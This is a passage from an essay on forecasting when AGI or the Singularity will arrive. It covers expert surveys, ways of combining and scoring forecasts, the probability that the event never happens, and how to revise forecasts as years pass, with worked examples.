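The figure of 1.04 is close to Kokotajlo's lower bound, which comes from a METR study that may have underestimated the uplift because programmers who valued AI were less likely to take part. Using 1.04 moves the date by two years. The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. So two reasonable people can get dates two and a half years apart from the same formula, even if both assume that growth will stay exponential.

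The group also tried two other methods, one based on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete and another on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only limited evidence for those dates, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results as they chose, but acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed what they already believed.

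### What surveys of researchers show

Katja Grace and colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Their 2023 survey, published in a journal in October 2025, collected forecasts from nearly 2,800 people who had published at leading conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, still treats it as the most recent large survey. The survey's combined forecast gives a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060.

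Another group of respondents, chosen at random, forecast when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reaches 50% only in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. This gap makes little sense, since occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every job. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption, so deployment shouldn't account for the gap.

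A change of wording therefore moved the median about five times as far as a year of rapid progress in AI did. Some respondents named the years by which they expected given probabilities, while others gave probabilities for fixed years. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can also move the result, by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Most researchers who build AI systems had probably never worked out a forecast in detail before they took the survey. Its results are good evidence that informed people disagree, but they don't show that the profession has settled on 2047.

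The method also obscures doubt about whether the event will ever happen. Each person gave only three points, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them before averaging the curves. The type of curve they used always rises to 100% eventually. Suppose someone doubts that the event will ever happen and gives it a 10% chance within ten years, 15% within twenty and 20% within fifty. The fitted curve would still rise to 100%, some centuries from now. The combined forecast's long tail of late dates may therefore partly reflect people who think the event will never happen.

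Surveying the same people repeatedly would at least show whether forecasts change because experts change their minds or because different experts are answering. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for this purpose and published its first results in November 2025. The panel also answers questions about the adoption and effects of AI, which helps separate forecasts of what machines can do from forecasts of how society will use them.

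Other methods give earlier dates than the survey. In their review, Sarma and colleagues find that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. (Language models wrote most of the review's first drafts, and its human authors directed and checked them.) Every method they examined has moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. They take this as a real signal, but warn that no forecasts of AGI have resolved yet, so nobody can check how accurate each method is. The methods also aren't fully independent, since people who trade on prediction markets read the models and the surveys.

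### Whether disagreement should widen a forecast

Ord recommends combining the forecasts of people who disagree. Someone who trusts two experts equally should average their probabilities rather than their median dates. Suppose one expert spreads all her probability evenly over 2027–2036, and the other spreads his evenly over 2047–2056. The average of their medians is the start of 2042, a date that both consider impossible. Averaging their probabilities gives 50% to each of the two decades and nothing to the years between. Real forecasts overlap more than this. Ord shows that the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra had much in common despite very different medians, and he thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast.

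Experts sometimes disagree because they are dating different events, as Erdil and Amodei were, and that kind of disagreement should not widen anyone's forecast. A forecaster should define the event first and count only the disagreement that remains. Sarma and colleagues conclude that a good deal remains, even among people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data.

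Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, share a team, a model and years of discussion, but a reader pointed out in August that their medians were no closer than before. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. In an explanation published by the AI Futures Project, he attributes much of their disagreement about when the Automated Coder will arrive to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding will lead to it in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer. On the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, they differ mainly over how fast AI will improve at "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. If Kokotajlo adopted Lifland's figure for that improvement, his estimate of the time to superintelligence would rise from 1 year to 1.75 years.

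When two such people can't find the argument that would settle the matter, Ord's advice works well, because an outsider has little reason to side completely with either. It works less well when experts hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds that AGI will arrive before 2040, and each finds independent evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Averaging their forecasts gives 70%. Combining their evidence multiplies the odds, (7 ÷ 3) × (7 ÷ 3) = 5.4 to 1, or about 84%. Averaging can therefore leave a forecast vaguer than the evidence warrants, so forecasters should share their reasons first.

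Equal trust also needs a justification. If one forecaster did clearly better on questions that have since been settled, such as the following year's benchmark scores, their forecast should get more weight. So far, the record gives both sides reason to be humble. In April 2025 the group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and Lifland chose 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he was glad he had made that allowance. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected that in 2027 AI would be able to replace researchers as well as programmers. It was wise to allow for unknown errors, but they could have made the model's date too late as easily as too early.

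### When a forecast is too wide

An extremely wide forecast still makes a strong claim, because putting more probability on distant centuries leaves less for nearer dates. Spreading probability evenly over the next thousand years could keep a forecaster from ever being embarrassed, but it would give the next decade only a 1% chance, which most of the evidence contradicts.

Ord's interval of 3 to 100 years is wide enough to raise the same suspicion, but he puts half his probability before the end of 2038. A forecaster with the same interval but a median of 2080 would give far less urgent advice. Anyone who publishes a wide interval should also publish the median, and preferably the chance of the event happening in the next few years.

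A wide forecast is useful if it would change what somebody does. Ord compares a government minister who hears about broad timelines with the mayor of a town beside a volcano. Experts give a 20% chance of an eruption next year, and the mayor decides to assume there won't be one, since the experts consider that credible too. The forecast is very uncertain, but it's precise enough to justify an evacuation plan.

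A real weakness of Ord's forecast is that hardly anything could show it to be wrong. If transformative AI arrived next year, or in 2150, he could reply that he had left a 10% chance at each end. The Singularity can happen at most once, so his forecast can't be checked the way rain forecasts are, by seeing whether it rained on 80% of the days given an 80% chance. Scoring rules, which reward forecasters for giving high probability to what happens, would penalize a needlessly wide spread, but they can't be applied until there is an outcome. The best available remedy is to link the distant forecast to nearer ones, as *AI 2027* did, and to adjust it when those turn out right or wrong.

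### Brooks's earliest and latest dates

Rodney Brooks found a format between a single year and a full set of probabilities. When he published his list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, he gave each one of three labels:

- "No earlier than" a date, for things that he thought would take longer than people expected.
- "By" a date, for things that he expected to have happened by then.
- "Not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050, when he would be 95.

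Some predictions have both an earliest and a latest date. For example, he expects dexterous robot hands no earlier than 2030 and, with luck, by 2040.

The labels are easy to understand and score, and Brooks can use them without pretending to know the year. They especially suit a sceptic, because the dispute is usually about whether something will happen as soon as its promoters claim. But they don't include probabilities. If good robot hands arrived in 2029, his prediction would be wrong, and nobody could tell whether he had thought this unlikely or fairly likely. "No earlier than 2048" for a robot as intelligent as a dog also leaves open whether he expects it in 2050 or 2250.

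Brooks's scorecard of January 2026 describes a difficulty that affects every format, which is that the terms of a forecast can change meaning before its date arrives. In 2018, he writes, a self-driving car meant one that took people where they wanted to go without any human control. Now people use the term for a car with nobody in the driver's seat, even if staff elsewhere watch over it and sometimes send it instructions. Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo has arguably already proved him wrong under the newer meaning, but the prediction still stands under the older one.

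Brooks is entitled to use the meaning he had in mind when he wrote, but he is scoring his own predictions, and a neutral judge might have counted Waymo's cars as self-driving. The meaning of "self-driving" changed in only eight years, and a self-driving car is much easier to define than general intelligence. A forecaster who names 2045 for the Singularity today can expect a long argument in 2045 about what the word meant in 2026. Spreading the probability over many dates doesn't prevent that argument, so a spread needs a written definition as much as a single date does.

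### Planning for several dates at once

Some decisions can't be spread across several dates. A ministry has to finish its emergency plan at some point, and a student has to choose a career. But the right deadline is seldom the median, because it depends on how bad it would be to be late. A government that wants a 90% chance of being ready before AI reaches a dangerous level has to finish preparing by the date when there is a 10% chance that AI has already reached it. That date was 2027 in Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reports it, and is about 2029 in Ord's own. These dates are about two years apart, although the medians of the two forecasts are eight years apart.

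Hedging here means giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. Ord thinks governments and universities hedge far too little. He also rejects waiting until the experts agree, since they may not agree until the event is under way, when only crude responses will be possible.

Ord suspects that people who already work on the risks of AI may lean too far towards early dates, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything they are working on. He thinks they probably undervalue projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as new research fields, organizations and books. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. He forecasts a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

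Suppose the book would do 10 units of good if it came out in time, and shorter projects would do 6 units in the same period whatever happens. On Ord's figures, the book is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 units, so he should write it. On Kokotajlo's forecast from January 2026, the chance of being too late was about 50%, so the book was worth only about 5 units and Ord should have chosen the shorter projects. They become the better choice once the chance of being too late passes 40%. If the group's November forecast is right, many five-year projects are already worth less than shorter ones.

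A critic of Ord's essay argued that most people should concentrate on early arrival even if they accept his wide spread. The critic's reasons were that few people work on the problem today, an early AI would arrive in a world that still looks familiar, and preparations for 2028 would mostly remain useful in 2040. In the table by presidential terms, arrival before January 2029 has a 28% chance, against 72% for everything else. Work on early arrival would therefore have the higher expected value if it did more than about 2.6 times as much good in the early scenario as other work did in the later ones.

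Even so, it wouldn't follow that everybody should do it. The first person to prepare for a neglected possibility usually achieves more than the thousandth, so the advantage shrinks as more people join. Ord therefore thinks in terms of a portfolio, in which one person may reasonably bet a whole career on an early date or a late one, as long as the community covers both.

Plans for a late arrival must account for a changed world as well as a longer wait. Ord notes that by 2035 there would be different political leaders and perhaps different leading AI companies. China might be making its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, and high unemployment might have transformed public opinion about AI. A plan that depends on knowing who runs which company would be of little use by then, but trained people and sound institutions would probably still be useful. People who had spent years warning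 that the Singularity would arrive in 2027 might also find that nobody listened to them any more.

Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what evidence would change a plan. Governments that assume AGI will arrive late could reconsider if, for example, AI systems completed software projects of several weeks without help, or if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. The review takes the same approach to AGI, and adds that not every policy depends on the date. Governments can, for instance, adjust help for displaced workers as the labour market changes.

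After the November forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

Some plans would also change the date. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. The 2040 date is a target, and reading it as the group's new forecast would repeat the confusion over *AI 2027*. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that nobody slows AI down, so they leave out the effect of the policy it recommends. Sarma and colleagues would like forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as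 how the dates would move under different investment or diplomatic choices. A minister deciding whether to support a slowdown needs at least two spreads of dates, one with the slowdown and one without.

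## How much probability to give "never", and how to revise it

Each of those spreads also needs a figure for the chance that the event never happens. Few forecasters publish one, and expert surveys have tended to omit the question or leave the answers out of their results.

### What experts have answered

In 2006 AI researchers met at Dartmouth College, fifty years after the workshop that gave their field its name, and voted on several questions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes some of the results. When the researchers voted on how soon machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 50 of the 123 voters (41%) chose "never", 50 chose "more than 50 years", and 23 chose something sooner.

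The 41% is the share of voters who chose "never", not the probability they gave it. Each person could choose only one answer, so someone who gave "never" 40%, "more than 50 years" 35% and earlier dates 25% would have voted "never" while thinking the event would probably happen. The wording also favoured "never", because "every other aspect" of human intelligence is a lot to simulate, and a machine might design better machines without most of it. Voters were less sceptical on narrower questions. Only 21% thought people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and only 14% thought so about its architecture.

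In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent about 550 people a questionnaire about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 170 people who answered were asked to name the years by which they would give such machines a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing, and they could tick "never" in place of any of the three years.

A person who ticked the 90% mark thought the probability of such machines existing would never reach 90%, so they gave "never" more than 10%. They did not necessarily expect that such machines would never exist.

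| Mark | People who ticked "never" | Probability of never that a tick implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | More than 90% |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | More than 50% |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | More than 10% |

If everyone answered consistently, about five out of six respondents gave "never" a probability of 10% or less. But some may not have answered consistently, because about 30 people ticked a box elsewhere in the questionnaire to say that no method would ever contribute to building such machines, while only seven ticked "never" at the 50% mark.

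The survey probably also understates doubt because respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which excludes war and collapse. Some sceptics may also have refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since its early decades, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied, to see whether they were more sceptical, but only three then answered. Their dates showed no greater scepticism, though three people are too few to draw a conclusion from.

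In a May 2024 survey, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) asked directly for the probability that no AI system will ever have experiences, such as seeing or feeling pain. AI researchers gave "never" a median of 10% and a mean of 29%, while the American public gave it a median of 25% and a mean of 37%. The researchers' mean was much higher than their median because they disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 50% or more.

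We can't transfer these percentages to the Singularity, which could come with or without machines that feel anything. But they show how much we can miss by asking only for dates. Researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance of AI experience by 2100 at 61% on average. "Never" accounts for about 29 points of the remaining 39%, so most of their doubt that it would happen this century was doubt that it would happen at all. Other respondents had to name the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, with no option of "never". Anyone who thought "never" had a 30% chance could not accurately name a year for 90%, because their probability would never rise above 70%. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the dates too early.

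The probability of "never" should be higher for the Singularity than for human-level AI, because human-level AI could arrive without a Singularity following. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of matching typical humans. The median answer was 75%, but it was 50% among the most-cited AI researchers who replied. The remaining probability includes both a longer delay and the outcome Walsh describes, in which machines overtake people without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance that human-level AI never arrives and a 10% chance that, if it does, no Singularity ever follows. The probability that the Singularity never happens is then 8% + 92% × 10%, or about 17%.

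### Averages and medians

Suppose a forecaster gives 99% to 2045 and 1% to "never". To calculate the average date, we need some year to stand for "never". If we use the year 10,000, the average is about 2125, and if we use the year 1,000,000, it's about 12,025. The average grows without limit as the stand-in year gets later. Since "never" is later than every year, even a tiny probability of it makes the average date infinite.

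Müller and Bostrom avoided this by leaving the "never" answers out of their averages. Very late dates still had a large effect. The average year for a 50% chance was 2081, while the median was 2040. The form accepted years up to 5000, and a single answer of 5000 would have raised the average by about 18 years.

A median depends only on the order of the answers. "Never" comes after every date, and it doesn't matter how far after. The forecaster with 1% on "never" has a median of 2045 whatever year we use as a stand-in. Putting the seven "never" answers back into the survey would hardly change the median of 2040. The 28 "never" answers at the 90% mark matter more, because including them puts the middle person about 60% of the way through the answers that named a year. The median is therefore probably somewhat later than the published 2075.

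A forecaster's own median also gets later as the probability of "never" grows, because the full 50% has to come from the probability assigned to dates. If "never" has 20%, the dates share 80%, and the median is the date by which 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%, of that share has accumulated. If "never" has 40%, the median is the date by which 83% of the remaining share has accumulated. There is no median date once "never" exceeds 50%, and no date for a 90% chance once it exceeds 10%. A forecaster with serious doubts should therefore publish the probability of "never" separately, then give dates that assume the event happens.

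### One forecast over forty years

Suppose that in January 2005, the year of Kurzweil's book, a forecaster gives "never" 20% and spreads the other 80% evenly over the forty years to January 2045, so each year gets 2%. When a year passes without the Singularity, the forecaster removes its 2% and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100% again.

By January 2026, 21 years have passed and 42% is gone. Of the remaining 58%, 20 points belong to "never" and 2 to the coming year:

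probability of never = 20 ÷ 58 = 34%

chance in the next year = 2 ÷ 58 = 3.4%

| January of | Never | Still to come | Chance in the next year | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 20% | 80% | 2.0% | Start of 2030 |
| 2015 | 25% | 75% | 2.5% | Start of 2035 |
| 2026 | 34% | 66% | 3.4% | Mid-2040 |
| 2035 | 50% | 50% | 5.0% | Start of 2045 |
| 2044 | 91% | 9% | 9.1% | None |

The chance of "never" and the chance that the Singularity will come in the next year both rise. The chance that it will come at all falls, but that chance is spread over fewer and fewer remaining years.

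The last column moves half a year later with each year that passes. Someone who published only the median would have said 2030 in 2005, 2035 in 2015 and 2040 in 2026, and would have been ridiculed with comparisons to fusion power. But this forecaster kept to the original forecast throughout and only ruled out the years that had passed. *Hope Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same kind of calculation to defend old technological forecasts against such ridicule. The defence is fair for anyone who published the whole forecast at the start, but not for someone who confidently predicted 2030.

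The bottom row is harder to accept, because hardly anyone who had expected the Singularity by 2045 would be 91% sure in January 2044 that it would never happen. Most would think it was late. The forecaster reaches 91% only because the original forecast gave no probability to any date after January 2045.

We can repair this by splitting the 80% into two equal parts. One part covers the same forty years, and the other covers two hundred years, to January 2205. At first each year gets 1% from the short part and 0.2% from the long one. After forty years without the Singularity, the short part is gone and the long part has lost 8 of its 40 points. That leaves 32 points for later dates and 20 for "never":

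probability of never = 20 ÷ 52 = 38%

After the same forty years, the first forecaster is certain of "never", but the second still thinks the Singularity will probably come. The second forecaster's chance for the next year drops to 0.4%, and "never" doesn't reach 50% until 2105. Anyone who says "by 2045 or never" is making the strong claim, perhaps without noticing, that the Singularity can't happen in 2046 or later.

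The starting figure matters at least as much. If the first forecaster had given "never" 5% and spread the rest in the same way, that 5% would have risen to only 10% by January 2026. A starting figure of 50% would have risen to 68%. Two people who started with these figures would still disagree about as much as they had 21 years earlier, although both had watched the same uneventful years and revised their forecasts correctly.

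### The hope function

The psychologists Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the same problem with a desk. You are looking for a letter, and there is an 80% chance that your assistant put it in one of the desk's eight drawers, each equally likely. You open the drawers one by one and find nothing. If L is the chance at the start that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number you have opened, then

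chance that the letter is in the desk = L × (n − i) ÷ (n − i × L)

chance that it is in the next drawer = L ÷ (n − i × L)

After seven empty drawers, the chance that the search will ever succeed has dropped from 80% to 33%, and the chance that it will succeed at the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. The table above applies the same formulas to 40 drawers instead of 8, with one drawer for each year.

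Falk and colleagues gave this problem, and a similar one about waiting for a late bus, to 61 students and school pupils. Only 12 got both directions right, and none got the numbers right. About two-thirds of the answers assumed that one of the chances stayed constant. Some insisted that the letter had an 80% chance of being in the desk however many drawers were empty, and others gave every drawer a 10% chance throughout the search. Many seemed to treat the probability as a fixed property of the desk, and some compared the search to a lottery or a run of births, where past results don't affect the next one.

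People make both mistakes about the Singularity. A forecaster who says in 2026, and again in 2040, that there is an 80% chance of a Singularity by 2045 has made the first mistake, unless new evidence has offset the years that passed without one. Someone who in 2040 still gives each year a 2% chance, because that was the figure in 2005, has made the second. The students were only answering questions on paper, and a reader of *Hope Function* doubted that those who gave the bus a fifty-fifty chance would have bet on it at even odds with one minute left.

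One student solved the problem without algebra by imagining two extra places outside the desk where the letter could be. Falk and colleagues then tried a version with ten drawers, two of them locked, and a third of a new group got it right. The same method works for the 2005 forecast. Its 20% for "never" equals ten years at 2% each, so we can imagine fifty equally likely years, ten of which never arrive. After 21 years without a Singularity, 29 are left, including those ten, so the probability of "never" rises to 10 ÷ 29, or 34%.

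The next drawer becomes more promising only because each empty drawer leaves fewer to search. Falk and colleagues also describe an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time. After seven failures, the chance that her letter is in the desk is still 61%, but the chance of finding it on the next try has fallen from 10% to 7.6%, because she may well open a drawer she has already searched.

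### Davidson's yearly chances

A widely used way of forecasting AGI resembles the professor's search. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treats each year since 1956 as one attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success every time. A failed year doesn't cross anything off a list. It only suggests that the chance is lower than people thought. Davidson's main version is equivalent to the more flexible form of Laplace's rule. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in N, then after n failures

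chance in the next year = 1 ÷ (N + n)

so the yearly chance falls as time passes, whereas in the forecast from 2005 it rose. Davidson rejects Laplace's original rule, where N = 2, because it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years of the Dartmouth workshop.

To choose N, he compared AGI with other ambitious projects. For example, he listed eleven major scientific and technological advances, which had taken a median of 75 years. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He calls the arguments for this range fairly weak.

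Davidson also tested a starting probability of 20% that AGI is impossible. The table shows how 64 years of failure to build AGI would have changed that figure by 2020.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | "Impossible" by 2020, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 300 | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 5.9% |

In Davidson's central version, 64 years without AGI raised the probability of "impossible" by only three points, while in the forecast from 2005, 21 years without a Singularity raised the probability of "never" by 14 points. As in Haldane's calculation, the difference comes from how surprising the failures were. The forecast from 2005 gave a 47.5% chance that a Singularity would take more than 21 years to arrive, if it was coming at all. Davidson's central version gave an 82% chance of 64 years without AGI, so those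 failures were not very surprising.

Davidson finds the large revision in the bottom row implausible and takes it as a strong reason to reject first-year chances that high.

Whether the yearly chance should rise or fall depends mainly on whether the forecaster has good grounds for a deadline. For it to rise, the forecaster must be confident that the Singularity, if it comes at all, will come by a particular year. Davidson's method has no deadline, so it suits someone who has no idea how much work remains.

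The first version implies that AGI was more likely to be built in 1957 than in 2007, which is obviously wrong. Davidson therefore tried a version in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. The yearly chance then starts very low, climbs for decades, and slowly declines. After about fifty years the two versions agreed to within a factor of two, because the number of remaining steps is unknown in both.

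The choice of what to count as an attempt makes a larger difference. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% if each year is one attempt, 8% if he counts growth in research effort, and 15% if he counts growth in the computing power behind the largest systems. The last two are higher because research effort and computing power have grown so fast that a recent decade contains many more attempts than an early one. His overall estimate is 8%, within a range from 1% to 18%, including a 10% starting probability that AGI is impossible.

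### When news outweighs the passing of time

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that there was still no AGI. He acknowledges that this excludes what some people consider the most important evidence, how close researchers are to AGI. In 2021 he calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would drop to 4.6%. The isolated person should therefore think AGI by 2036 is less likely now than it seemed in 2021, while nearly everyone who has followed the news thinks it is more likely.

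We can see why by comparing the two kinds of evidence in the forecast from 2005. If 2026 passes without the Singularity, "never" rises from 34% to 36%, and its odds rise from 20:38 to 20:36, or by about 6%. A piece of news would cancel that increase if it were about 6% more likely when the Singularity is coming than when it never comes. If the news were twice as likely when the Singularity is coming, the odds of "never" would fall to 10:36 and its probability to 22%, undoing nearly all of the increase since 2005.

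The ratio is hard to choose. METR's findings at Anthropic might well be twice as likely if human-level AI is coming as if present methods were about to fail for good. They are weaker evidence against Walsh's version of never, which also allows for impressive early gains. The same news can therefore greatly reduce the probability that human-level AI never comes while hardly changing the probability that no intelligence explosion follows it. Reports of the same progress from several companies also shouldn't count as independent evidence.

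Forecasters also change their dates in response to news. Between January and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. If they had learned nothing in those three months, their medians would have moved slightly later, as in the table. AI Futures Project explains that the medians moved earlier because the length of programming tasks that AI could handle was growing faster than both had thought. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, he also reduced his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one.

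A forecaster can expect the probability of "never" to rise next year without having a reason to raise it now, because a very likely small rise is balanced by an unlikely fall to zero. In January 2026, the forecaster from 2005 gave "never" a 34% probability. They gave a 3.4% chance that the Singularity would come that year, which would send "never" to zero, and a 96.6% chance that it wouldn't, which would raise "never" to 36%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 34%, so the expected change is zero.

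This also means that someone can revise correctly for decades and get further from the truth. A reader of the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* gave the example of travellers who are unsure whether there is a waterfall ahead. Every mile without one makes them more confident that there isn't. If the waterfall is at the very end, all of those revisions were in the wrong direction. The same will be true of the forecaster from 2005 if the Singularity comes in December 2044.

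### Scoring a forecast before the event

We can't yet tell whether a forecast for the Singularity was right, but we can score it on the years so far. Every forecast implies a probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year. After each year, we take that probability, subtract 1 if the event has happened or 0 if it hasn't, and square the result. The score is the sum of these squares so far, and lower is better. Meteorologists use a similar measure for forecasts of rain.

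Scoring forecasts by their squared error rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has a 30% chance of happening by some year. If they say 30%, their expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If they say 0% to look decisive, it is 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. Any figure other than the one they believe gives them a higher expected penalty.

A point forecast has no probabilities, so we set its probability that the Singularity has happened to 0% before the forecast date and 100% from then on. For "never", the probability is 0% throughout. In the table, we score five forecasts from January 2005, first up to the end of 2025 and then up to the end of 2064 under three possible outcomes.

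| Forecast | Score by end of 2025 | Singularity in 2030 | Singularity in 2045 | None by end of 2064 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2015" | 11 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| "2045" | 0 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| "Never" | 0 | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| 20% never, the rest over 40 years | 1.3 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 21.7 |
| 20% never, the rest split between 40 and 200 years | 0.5 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

If the event happens, a point forecast's score is the number of years by which it missed, so "2015" and "2045" would both score 15 for a Singularity in 2030. The forecast that also allows for two hundred years ranks second in every final column, but it avoids the very large penalties possible with each of the others.

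So far, "2045" and "never" both have perfect scores. The two spreads have small penalties because they gave some probability to a Singularity before 2026. They may make up for these penalties later, so the current scores are a poor guide to the final ones. As long as nothing happens, the scoring favours later dates, but for now 2045, 2226 and "never" all get the same score.

We also shouldn't count the years as separate tests. If the Singularity came in 2030, "never" would score 35, but that would be one mistake counted again at the end of each year. We should compare forecasts only over years that all of them covered, because someone who published a forecast in 2025 already knew that the previous twenty years had passed without a Singularity.

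Treating a point forecast as 100% certain is harsh on people who meant it as a median, but they can avoid this by publishing probabilities.

### Markers for claims that no living person can check

Nobody who reads "not before 2226" today will live to that date, and "never" has no date at which it could be confirmed. We can test such claims within a lifetime only by finding earlier events that are more likely under one claim than under another.

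Several forecasters already check themselves like this. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence published a set of predictions for the year. By early March, according to its post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the prediction about the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked much too cautious. The blog's author later decided that AI had also refuted the prediction that it wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, then found on closer inspection that the result was less clear. Markers therefore need to be worded as carefully as the main forecast.

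*Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes later surprises harder to explain away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of people's predictions of AI progress one year ahead. The survey has a 2026 edition, so it can become a record of who forecasts well.

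The choice of markers affects the grade. When the AI Futures Project compared events with *AI 2027* again in August, its results ranged from 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also lists misses that can't be expressed as a percentage of that pace. The scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened, and a poll measuring how much AI mattered to the public showed no rise. Neither miss is much evidence of how soon machines will be able to do research, so neither should move a forecast for the Singularity very far.

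To tell long-range claims apart, we need markers, which are events that are more likely under some claims than others. Suppose we give equal probability to three views: the Singularity comes by 2045; it comes around 2200 because present methods stall; or, in Walsh's view, machines reach human level but an intelligence explosion never follows. Our marker is whether, by the end of 2035, AI systems have developed a better successor without any human researchers. The percentages in the first row are invented.

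| | By 2045 | Around 2200 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the marker on this view | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Probability of the view if the marker happens | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Probability of the view if it doesn't | 17% | 50% | 33% |

The marker separates a near date from a distant one very well, but the probability of "never" stays at exactly 33% whatever the marker shows. Slightly different figures would move that probability a little, but people who disagree about "never" can easily agree on what such a marker will show.

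To test "never", we need to measure whether the gains shrink. If AI systems do develop their own successors, the next marker could be three successors in a row that each bring a smaller improvement than the one before, on a measure chosen in advance. Suppose the probability of this is 20% on the first view, 50% on the second and 90% on Walsh's. The probability of "never" would then rise from 33% to 65% if it happened, and fall to 6% if it didn't.
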